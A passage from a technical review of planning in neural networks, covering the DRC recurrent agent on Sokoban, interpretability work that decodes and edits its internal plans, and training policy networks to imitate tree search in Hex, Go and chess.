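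The ordinary, "unfiltered" levels in this test set seem to demand less planning than Sokoban's reputation implies. To make their harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) and erased its memory before every move, so it had only a few layers and could not continue a computation from one move to the next. It still solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. An agent sees the new position after each move and can choose afresh, so a few layers of pattern recognition are enough to solve most of these levels. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence of planning. The VIN and ATreeC probably scored low because they suited the task poorly or were hard to train, since such a shallow network could do much better.

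The DRC also did well in Boxworld and MiniPacman. In Boxworld, an agent collects coloured keys to open matching boxes, and opening the wrong box can use up a key it needs. The DRC solved about 80% of these puzzles after 200 million steps, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet, though several methods eventually came close to 100%. In MiniPacman, it learned faster than the ResNets and scored higher.

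### Stacking and repeating

To find out what made the DRC work, Guez and colleagues spread the same nine module computations across different numbers of modules and ticks.

| Version | Modules | Ticks per action | Result on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | Learned fastest and reached 99% on unfiltered levels |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | Learned more slowly at first, with a similar final score |
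| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | Did worse, with only as many weights as DRC(1,1) |

When trained on the medium-difficulty levels instead, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly but ended ahead, with 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. Repeating layers within a move therefore sped up learning but wasn't necessary for a good final score. This differs from the VIN experiments, where tying the weights helped at every amount of data. Memory between moves may explain part of the difference, since even DRC(9,1) reuses the weights of its nine modules at every move.

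The shape of the memory mattered more. The flat LSTM loses the board's layout when it squeezes the encoded board through a layer of 200 units, and it finished 25 points below the DRC with about as many weights. Gates mattered too. A simpler gated module with half the weights did nearly as well as the ConvLSTM, while a module with no gates was unstable. The extra connections made less difference. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly but reached the same score, and without the feedback from the top module to the bottom one, it scored slightly lower and varied more between runs.

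### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained agents repeatedly on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels. The larger network, DRC(3,3), memorised less than the smaller DRC(1,1), contrary to what one might expect. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points more of its training levels than of the test levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. The larger network also generalised better when both learned to imitate an expert, although their training errors on small sets were similar.

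Surprisingly, agents trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their training levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large, varied set contains enough easy levels for an agent to progress gradually to harder ones. With few levels, an agent may never solve many of them even once.

These experiments show that more computation improved generalisation within the DRC family. They don't show that a DRC needs less data than a built-in planner, because no VIN, ATreeC or I2A was trained on the small sets. The only evidence on that comes from the early columns of the two comparison tables, where the VIN does better in the gridworld and the DRC does better in Sokoban.

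The results with extra boxes are stronger. Guez and colleagues trained on levels with four boxes and tested with up to seven. The share of levels solved fell by only 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3), which solved more than 90% of seven-box levels, and by 18.5 points for DRC(1,1). I2A, in its original experiments, had lost 34 points over the same range. DRC transferred better even though it lacks I2A's built-in model of what each push does, which ought to help when the number of boxes changes and the rules stay the same.

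### Extra thinking time

In the third test, the agent had to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its actions had no effect, so the network kept running on an unchanged image. Each waiting step gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks. Guez and colleagues took five networks trained on unfiltered levels and ran each on the same 5,000 medium levels. The extra steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5 percentage points, but they did not help a flat LSTM.

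The flat LSTM is a weak control, because it was a poor Sokoban player and may have had no useful computation to continue. The test doesn't work on the ResNet, which has no memory and so produces the same output every time for an unchanged image. The gain does show that the DRC normally makes its first move before its computation is complete, and that it could use more ticks than it had before any one move in training.

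Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found nearly the same effect. Six waiting steps raised the share of medium levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The network solved about 77% of these levels without waiting, so the extra steps let it solve roughly a fifth of the levels it would otherwise have failed.

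Taufeeque and colleagues also examined why the extra steps helped. On levels that the agent solved only with them, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, a short-sighted move that Sokoban's rewards encourage. The extra steps also helped more on levels with longer solutions. But the number of extra steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a classical search algorithm, examined to solve it, so what makes a level hard for the DRC is not what makes it hard for a standard search.

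Most of the benefit of the forced wait appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network got better at choosing when to take its time on medium levels, so the forced wait helped less.

### Hard levels and a real tree search

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with Levin tree search on their hardest set, 3,332 levels that a well-trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts. Levin tree search is an explicit search that explores move sequences roughly in order of their probability under a policy network, with a penalty for length. The policy network was a DRC(1,1).

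| Method | Hard levels solved | Total evaluation time |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1), no search | 80% | under 48 minutes |
| Levin tree search guided by DRC(1,1) | 94% | 10 hours |

If both ran on the full set, the network took less than a second per level and the search about 11 seconds. The search left 6% of levels unsolved, compared with 20% for the network, so explicit search still had a clear advantage when time allowed. The search used the weaker network as its guide, but it also had the exact rules of the game. The choice of levels may also put the DRC at a disadvantage, since the set consists of levels that a closely related network had failed. Nobody ran the search with DRC(9,1) as its guide or stopped it after 48 minutes, so the table doesn't show which method is better with the same computing time.

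### How fair was the comparison?

The VIN assumes that each square is a state, which isn't true in Sokoban. The original network also looks up its plan at the agent's position, which the Sokoban agents had to find in the image. Guez and colleagues therefore gave the VIN an image encoder and a learned attention mask that selects which squares of the value map to read. They tried 102 combinations of settings and reported the five best runs, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain its 56% score. The result shows that a built-in planner is a handicap when its definition of a state doesn't fit the task. It is little evidence against built-in planning where the definition does fit, and in the gridworld the VIN was nearly level with the DRC.

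ATreeC had a different disadvantage, because its abstract state is a flat vector and so it lost the layout of the board before the tree planning began. The flat LSTM lost the layout in a similar way and also did badly, which suggests that some of ATreeC's shortfall comes from the vector rather than the tree. Guez and colleagues also left out the reward grounding that ATreeC's designers had found useful. A tree whose nodes were 10×10 grids might have done much better.

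I2A's 84% is below the roughly 90% that Weber and colleagues reported for 15-step rollouts. Guez and colleagues explain that the original agent trained on an endless supply of new levels, so it could not overfit, and had a pretrained environment model. Theirs trained on a fixed set of levels and had to learn its model from the same data as its policy. These choices make the comparison with the DRC more equal, because the DRC had no pretraining either, but they put I2A in a weaker position than its designers intended. At about 90%, I2A would still have trailed the CNN, the ResNet and the DRC, though the gap to the CNN would have been very small.

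The original I2A paper had reached the opposite conclusion about model-free networks because its baselines were shallow or poorly trained, which accounted for a large part of I2A's lead. Even the wider of its two standard networks had only three convolutional layers and solved 70% of levels. Guez and colleagues' CNN had many more layers but only about 2 million weights, compared with I2A's 7.8 million, and it solved 92%. The training method had also changed, from one with 32 to 64 parallel workers to one with 200 workers and four graphics cards per learner.

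The tuning favoured the DRC in some ways and the planners in others. Guez and colleagues developed the DRC and chose its settings on Sokoban, which helps it there. But they reported the average of five runs with fixed settings for the DRC and the best five runs from a sweep for the VIN and ATreeC, which favours the planners. They also picked a separate ResNet for each domain. They list 52.6 million weights for the Sokoban ResNet, but Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3.07 million in the same design, which makes it a network of moderate size. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the original team confirmed that some of its numbers were misprints.

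These corrections do not change the ranking in Sokoban. But they weaken the claim that built-in planning itself was the problem, because each planner also differed from the DRC in how it represented the board.

### How generic is the DRC?

In their later Sokoban experiments with Thinker, Chung and colleagues attribute the DRC's large lead over earlier agents to a prior that suits the game. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, its filters cover neighbouring squares, and a push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues call these biases weak and common. They are common, but they were strong enough to account for the gap between an agent that reached 99% and one that reached 74%.

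The Atari results support this reading. Guez and colleagues ran the DRC, without retuning it, on five games they thought required planning, and it matched or beat strong published scores. But DRC(3,3) clearly beat flat LSTMs on only two of the five, Asteroids and Up'n Down. Atari screens are also spatial, but their objects don't sit on a small board where one memory cell can represent one square.

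The same Thinker experiments also tested other agents, including MuZero, I2A, ATreeC, a VIN, a ResNet and DreamerV3, which learns a model and trains its policy inside it. After 20 million frames, the original DRC and Thinker each solved at least 80% of levels, while no other agent solved more than 21%. After 50 million frames, the best of the others solved only 45%. MuZero's low score probably reflects slow learning more than a limit on what it can learn, since another team's MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes DRC(3,3) as the best model-free agent in Sokoban and a rival to MuZero.

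Training a DRC is not entirely reliable. Chung and colleagues' version learned more slowly than the original and reached a lower peak. Taufeeque and colleagues also found replication difficult. They eventually matched the published curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but not for DRC(1,1). They trained their two networks only on unfiltered levels.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
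|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The ResNet almost caught up on unfiltered levels but remained 17 points behind on medium levels, although it had more than twice as many weights. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that recurrence has a benefit that feedforward depth does not easily replace. However, the medium set contains only levels that the DRC(1,1) without memory had failed ten times. Because the ResNet also lacks memory, the filter may have selected levels that are especially hard for networks without it.

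### Reading the plan from outside

Test scores can't show whether an agent works from a plan, so *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* measures how well an observer can predict what an agent will do next. Chung and colleagues trained four Sokoban agents for 25 million steps each. They classed MuZero and Thinker as "explicit" planners because both simulate futures in a model, and the DRC as an "implicit" planner because it behaves as if it plans but has no such model. They classed the fourth agent, a feedforward network trained by the same model-free method as the DRC, as non-planning. On one graphics card, MuZero took about seven days to train and the DRC two.

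For each agent, Chung and colleagues used a separate network to predict the next five actions from the current position and the agent's chosen action. They then added the agent's inner state to the network's input: simulated rollouts for the explicit planners, memory from every tick for the DRC, and the last convolutional layer for the feedforward agent. The rollouts more than doubled the accuracy for MuZero, but the DRC's memory and the feedforward agent's last layer gave only moderate improvements.

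The DRC's memory might contain a plan that was hard for the predictor to decode. It might also just encode the position in a form that is easier to learn from, which would explain why a supposedly non-planning network helped as well. Chung and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have since found a representation of the DRC's future moves inside the network.

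Chung and colleagues also tested an event that had no effect on reward. They painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The inner states of the DRC and the feedforward agent didn't help with this prediction, probably because the colour was irrelevant to both agents. The explicit planners' rollouts did help, because their model had learned to predict the whole image. A built-in model can therefore track things that don't affect reward, if its designers train it to.

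Chung and colleagues also predicted the DRC and the feedforward agent, which have no explicit model of their own, by training a separate world model alongside them and running each agent inside it for five steps. With an accurate model, this predicted both agents better than the explicit planners' own rollouts predicted the planners. They then made the models less accurate by shrinking them, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Action predictions generally worsened less for the explicit planners. A planner that chooses its moves with a flawed model still tends to follow the resulting plan, whereas an agent simulated in a flawed model encounters positions it never met in training and may behave differently from the real one.

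## What the generic recurrent agents compute

The DRC does better with extra thinking time, as a planner should, but we can't tell from its scores what it does with that time. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of ordinary Sokoban levels. They checked whether its memory held future moves and whether editing those stored moves changed what the agent did.

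### A plan laid out on the board

They used linear probes, small classifiers that pick a category from weighted sums of a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

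Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one module's memory held for that square, so it had 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. It still did far better than a probe that received the raw board. Including the eight neighbouring squares barely helped the memory probes, which suggests that the network stores what will happen at each square in its memory for that square.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), using the hardest levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. TreeQN's designers had found that their agent often didn't follow the highest-scoring branch of its built-in tree, so in this respect the generic network's plan predicted behaviour better than TreeQN's tree did.

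Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes that read a module's whole memory predicted the next ten actions only slightly better than probes that read the board. The plan is more like a map covered in arrows, which can show several routes without showing which the agent will take first. This may explain why Chung and colleagues found that the DRC's memory only moderately improved predictions of the agent's next five moves.

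### Watching plans form and editing them

When Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after every tick, they saw short segments appear at boxes and targets and then grow. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network often extended several in the same tick. These examples came from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but a broader measurement was consistent with them. In 1,000 episodes where the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

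The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the network initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one. It even formed plans on boards with no agent, where there was no move to choose.

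To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by taking the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each type, with randomly initialised probes as a control.

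| Edited module | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual box moves on the hardest levels and succeeded in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. When they stopped editing, the network usually replaced the bad plan with a better one.

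Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. They conclude that most circles give the network time to compute. The DRC learned to get more computation by taking extra steps, whereas MuZero's designers set the number of simulations for each move.

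### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces these plans to the network's weights. The analysis found that 59 of the 96 output channels across the three modules hold paths. A "box-right" channel, for example, is strongly active at squares from which the agent will push a box right, so a researcher can read the plan without a probe. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

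The network builds a path as follows:

1. Filters that read the image activate a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. "Plan extension kernels", which are 3×3 recurrent filters, copy this activation one square further along the channel's direction. Some work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. Weaker kernels turn corners by passing activation to the channel for another direction.
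3. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the extension. The same kernels carry negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so the strongest direction wins.

In a simplified row, a box in cell 1 has to reach a target in cell 7, so the path consists of "right" at cells 1 to 6. The image filters activate cell 1, where the box is, and cell 6, next to the target. One convolution adds cells 2 and 5, and a second adds cells 3 and 4, which completes the path. Value iteration works only backward from the goal, so it needs six sweeps to give cell 1 a value.

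Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is finished.

In a test of the erasing step, the negative values at walls were forced to be positive, and in one level the plan then ran straight through a wall. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so they are not specific to one training run. The suppression between directions was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

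### Compared with value iteration and MCTS

| | Value iteration | MCTS, as in MuZero | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | One value per state | A tree of states with visit counts and average results | For each square and direction, how strongly the plan includes that move |
| How it spreads | Outward from rewards, one step per sweep | Forward from the current state, one new state per simulation | Forward from boxes and backward from targets, many squares at once |
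| How it compares alternatives | Takes the maximum over actions | Average result plus a bonus, then visit counts | Directions suppress each other at each square |
| Model | Explicit transitions and rewards | A simulator or a learned model | Kernels that encode where a move leads, plus stop signals at obstacles |
| Value estimate | The stored numbers | Network estimates at new states, averaged up the tree | No separate value found for each plan, though the activations partly act as one |

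The DRC's algorithm resembles value iteration more than MCTS. A small filter repeatedly updates every square from its neighbours. The network builds no search tree, and the channels that researchers have interpreted contain no complete picture of a future board. Like a VIN, the DRC uses the same kernel everywhere, and it learned negative activations at walls much as the VIN learned negative rewards there. But in value iteration, each cell takes the maximum over its options, so a low value has no effect when a better option exists. In the DRC, the negative activation travels back from the wall and erases the path that led to it.

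The most important difference is that a VIN's numbers represent the values of states, while the DRC's represent planned moves. Sokoban has far too many states to fit on a VIN's board-shaped map, but the paths of all four boxes fit on one board because each path needs only the squares it crosses. This probably explains part of the DRC's lead over the VIN in Sokoban, along with the VIN's training difficulties. The drawback is that a map of paths doesn't show which box to move first, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes.

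The two algorithms also prefer short routes for different reasons. Value iteration prefers them because it discounts future rewards. The DRC's activations don't measure length, but the network usually chooses a shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. To show this, the researchers loaded the network's memory with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares. When each route needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

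This mechanism also limits how far the DRC can plan. When it ran on a 40×40 board, with a small probe replacing its final layers (which only fit 10×10 boards), its activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Multiplying the weights of certain recurrent kernels by 1.2 let it solve that level, but larger factors made the activations chaotic. Exact value iteration doesn't have this problem, because discounted values shrink with distance but keep their order. Similar fading might explain why the performance of the GPPN, another generic recurrent network, collapsed on long mazes, though nobody has examined its weights in this way.

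### Does this count as search?

A network can hold a plan without having searched for it, since it might produce one likely route and adjust it by rules of thumb without comparing alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan in its memory, and the lack of any link between its thinking time and the amount of search A* needed also supported this conclusion.

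The later analysis of path channels, by some of the same researchers, answers part of this objection. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network's memory at the same time, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore generates competing routes and selects between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

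It remains doubtful whether the DRC evaluates outcomes, since the experiment with the 13-square route shows that it can choose the worse of two workable plans. But some search algorithms don't assign values either. Breadth-first search explores outward and returns the first route that connects, which is the shortest because all routes grow at the same rate. The DRC seems to do something similar for the route of a single box. This counts as search under this report's definition, which is generating several candidate futures and comparing them, although the DRC mostly compares which route connects first and most strongly.

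The evidence is weaker for whole solutions, which also involve the order in which the boxes are pushed and the choice of targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network reassign boxes to targets, but only in selected examples, and local suppression between paths could produce the same change. No experiment has shown the DRC holding two complete solutions to a level and choosing between them.

### Other networks and other games

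Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in DRC(9,1), which has nine modules and runs each once per move, and in DRC(1,9), which has one module and runs it for nine ticks per move. A network with enough modules in sequence therefore doesn't need repeated ticks within a move to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their main findings also held for DRC(1,1), which runs its single module only once per move but can continue a plan in its memory from one move to the next.

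The feedforward ResNet has no memory and repeats no layer, yet both teams found plans in it, and Taufeeque and colleagues could change its behaviour by editing those plans. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to represent a plan. But the ResNet has to rebuild its plan from scratch at every move, which is consistent with its lower score on medium-difficulty levels.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, partially check the Sokoban result. They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without giving them Bush and colleagues' findings or web access. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at locating the representations of future moves, but did not find that the network plans both forward and backward.

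The study mainly measures how well AI systems do research, and it adds no new planning agent or game. It also isn't fully independent of the original paper, because Chung worked on both and the AI models, which date from 2026, may have been trained on it. Still, two rival research systems given the same materials recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so the models were probably not just recalling the answers. The result modestly supports the claim that the plan is easy to locate, but it doesn't support the bidirectional account.

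Evidence from other games is limited. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC trained on MiniPacman, which is also played on a small grid. All the networks in which these teams found plans are convolutional, and their layout matches the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cautions that transformers and LSTMs with flat memory may learn a different algorithm, and Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

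## Training a policy network to imitate tree search

The DRC learned to plan from rewards alone. Distillation gives a network much more guidance by training it to copy moves that a search has already found. The network has no tree or simulations built into its layers, so its play without the search shows how much of the search's benefit ordinary weights can capture.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their training loop expert iteration. The "apprentice" is a policy network, and the "expert" is an MCTS that uses the apprentice as a guide. Each round has four steps:

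1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it visited each move.
3. A network trains to predict the expert's choices and becomes the new apprentice.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

They tested the loop on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The obvious training target is the move that the search finally chose. Anthony and colleagues instead used the share of visits that each move received, with the loss

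$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_a\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log\pi(a|s)$$

Here $n(s,a)$ counts the visits to move $a$ from position $s$, and $n(s)$ is the total. Suppose a search of 10,000 simulations visits one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times. The chosen-move target would assign the moves probabilities of 1 and 0, while the visit target would assign them 0.51 and 0.49. Training on the visit target therefore puts less pressure on the network to use capacity on choices that hardly matter.

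The network trained on chosen moves and the one trained on visits failed to predict the expert's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57% of games, and one with a 200-point lead about 75%.

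The choice of training positions also mattered. The first training set came from games that the search had played, but a network playing without search reaches different positions. Adding 300,000 positions from the network's own games gained another 120 points. The resulting network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it was trained to imitate, so the two were about equally strong.

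The teacher in that test was weak because it evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The same search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided version, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won only 56%. The apprentice had matched its teacher and made a much stronger teacher possible, and this happens again in every round.

### The AlphaZero target

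The AlphaGo Zero team developed the same loop independently and applied it to Go, using about 100,000 times as much computation in training by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. One network outputs both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its loss as

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

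The search policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from the visit counts, $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and the last term penalizes large weights. AlphaZero applied this approach to chess and shogi. MuZero's loss also includes a reward term and covers the learned model's unrolled steps.

The policy output learns to predict what the search would play, and the value output learns to predict who wins games in which both sides search. When the network later plays without search, its value estimates still describe games between stronger players than itself.

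### What the visit counts compute

MCTS seems to have little in common with the model-free update, which makes an action more likely if its return was higher than expected. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the two are closely related. They prove that the visit counts approximately solve this problem:

$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,y)\right],\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

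Here $y$ ranges over all possible policies for the current position, $q(a)$ is the search's average result for action $a$, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of actions. The first term favours actions with good results. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y(a)}$, which grows as $y$ moves away from the prior. The exact solution is

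$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-q(a)}$$

where the number $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To connect this to the search, Grill and colleagues define the visit share $\hat\pi(a)=\frac{1+n(a)}{|A|+N}$, which counts one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. The search's selection rule then amounts to choosing the action with the largest $q(a)+\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)/\hat\pi(a)$. They prove that adding visits to this action raises the bracketed objective fastest, so each simulation shifts the visit shares slightly toward a higher objective. If $\bar\pi$ stayed fixed during the search, each visit share would be within $\frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}$ of $\bar\pi(a)$.

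The eight-simulation example in the MuZero section can serve as a check. The priors were 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the final averages were 0.2 and 0.8. With $c=1.25$, $\lambda_N$ is 0.354 and the exact solution gives A 0.33 and B 0.67, while the visit shares, including the extra visits, are 0.4 and 0.6. With the same averages after 800 simulations, $\lambda_N$ would fall to 0.044 and the solution would give B 0.95. The solution therefore depends less on the prior and more on the search averages as the number of simulations grows.

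Distillation changes the network's scores in proportion to the difference between the target and the prior. When the penalty is strong, expanding the exact solution gives approximately

$$\bar\pi(a)-\pi_\theta(a)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_N}\,\pi_\theta(a)\left(q(a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b)\,q(b)\right)$$

Apart from the factor $1/\lambda_N$, the right-hand side is the policy gradient for a softmax policy. It raises the score of every action that is better than average and lowers the rest. In the example, it gives an increase of 0.36 for B, close to the exact figure of 0.37. The main difference from ordinary model-free training is the source of the value estimates. A model-free method evaluates only the action taken, based on what followed, while a search estimates the values of several actions by looking ahead from the same position.

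The loss rewards the policy network for matching the search's final distribution over moves, but not for representing the tree, the simulated positions or the order in which the search examined them. If the trained network looks ahead, it does so because looking ahead helped it match that distribution.

Grill and colleagues also replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, the modified agent learned faster and scored much higher, mostly because its policy had better targets. Visit counts from only five simulations are coarse, and the target can't improve on the prior for an action the search never tried. With 50 simulations, the two versions performed similarly.

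### How much strength is lost without search

The AlphaGo Zero team tested their final network with and without search in a tournament against earlier Go programs. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
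| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. But it was rated 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though ratings so far apart are only rough.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a gap of similar size, with 1,658 Elo for its network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

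Such gaps persist partly because the search improves whenever the network guiding it improves, so the network is always learning from a stronger player.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their size and training time. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo.

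On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search tree at play time from 1 to 512 nodes. With each tenfold increase in training computation, he could cut the computation at play time by a factor of about 15 and keep the same strength, until the tree had only one node. At that rate, cutting the computation per move 512-fold would take about 200 times as much training. The extra training is worthwhile for a network that will play many games, since it is done only once.

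Jones was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily replace the other. He suggests the key difference is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

The exchange rate may not hold in larger games. On 9×9 Hex, his best agents matched a program that plays perfectly, so the maximum possible strength was within reach. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these games are also small, and the finding covers only training.

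### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the move evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that uses classical search rather than MCTS. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in 530 million positions, which produced 15 billion training examples and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and chooses the one with the highest score.

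The training target made a difference here too. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) retrained the same kind of network with targets that spread each evaluation over neighbouring categories instead of assigning it to one. On chess puzzles, this closed the gap to AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move.

The strongest published results from 2025 and 2026 come from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-weight transformer on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 nodes per move. They tested it as a "policy" player, which makes the move the network gives the highest probability, and as a "value" player, which evaluates every legal move and picks the best.

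| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, value | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |

The policy player is a cleaner test of play without search than the value player, which compares every legal move and so arguably searches one move deep. The policy player was stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' network and used less than a fiftieth of the computation.

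The policy player was also 278 points stronger than a convolutional network of nearly the same size. Monroe and colleagues' network takes each square of the board as a unit of input and can adjust its attention to the way pieces move. How much a network learns from search examples therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as on the search itself.

These ratings can't be compared directly with those of human players. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points this out and avoids the common label "grandmaster level", since nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Full engines are rated on yet another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for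 Leela with search, but subtracting the searchless ratings from these would not show how much search adds.

### Training for play without search

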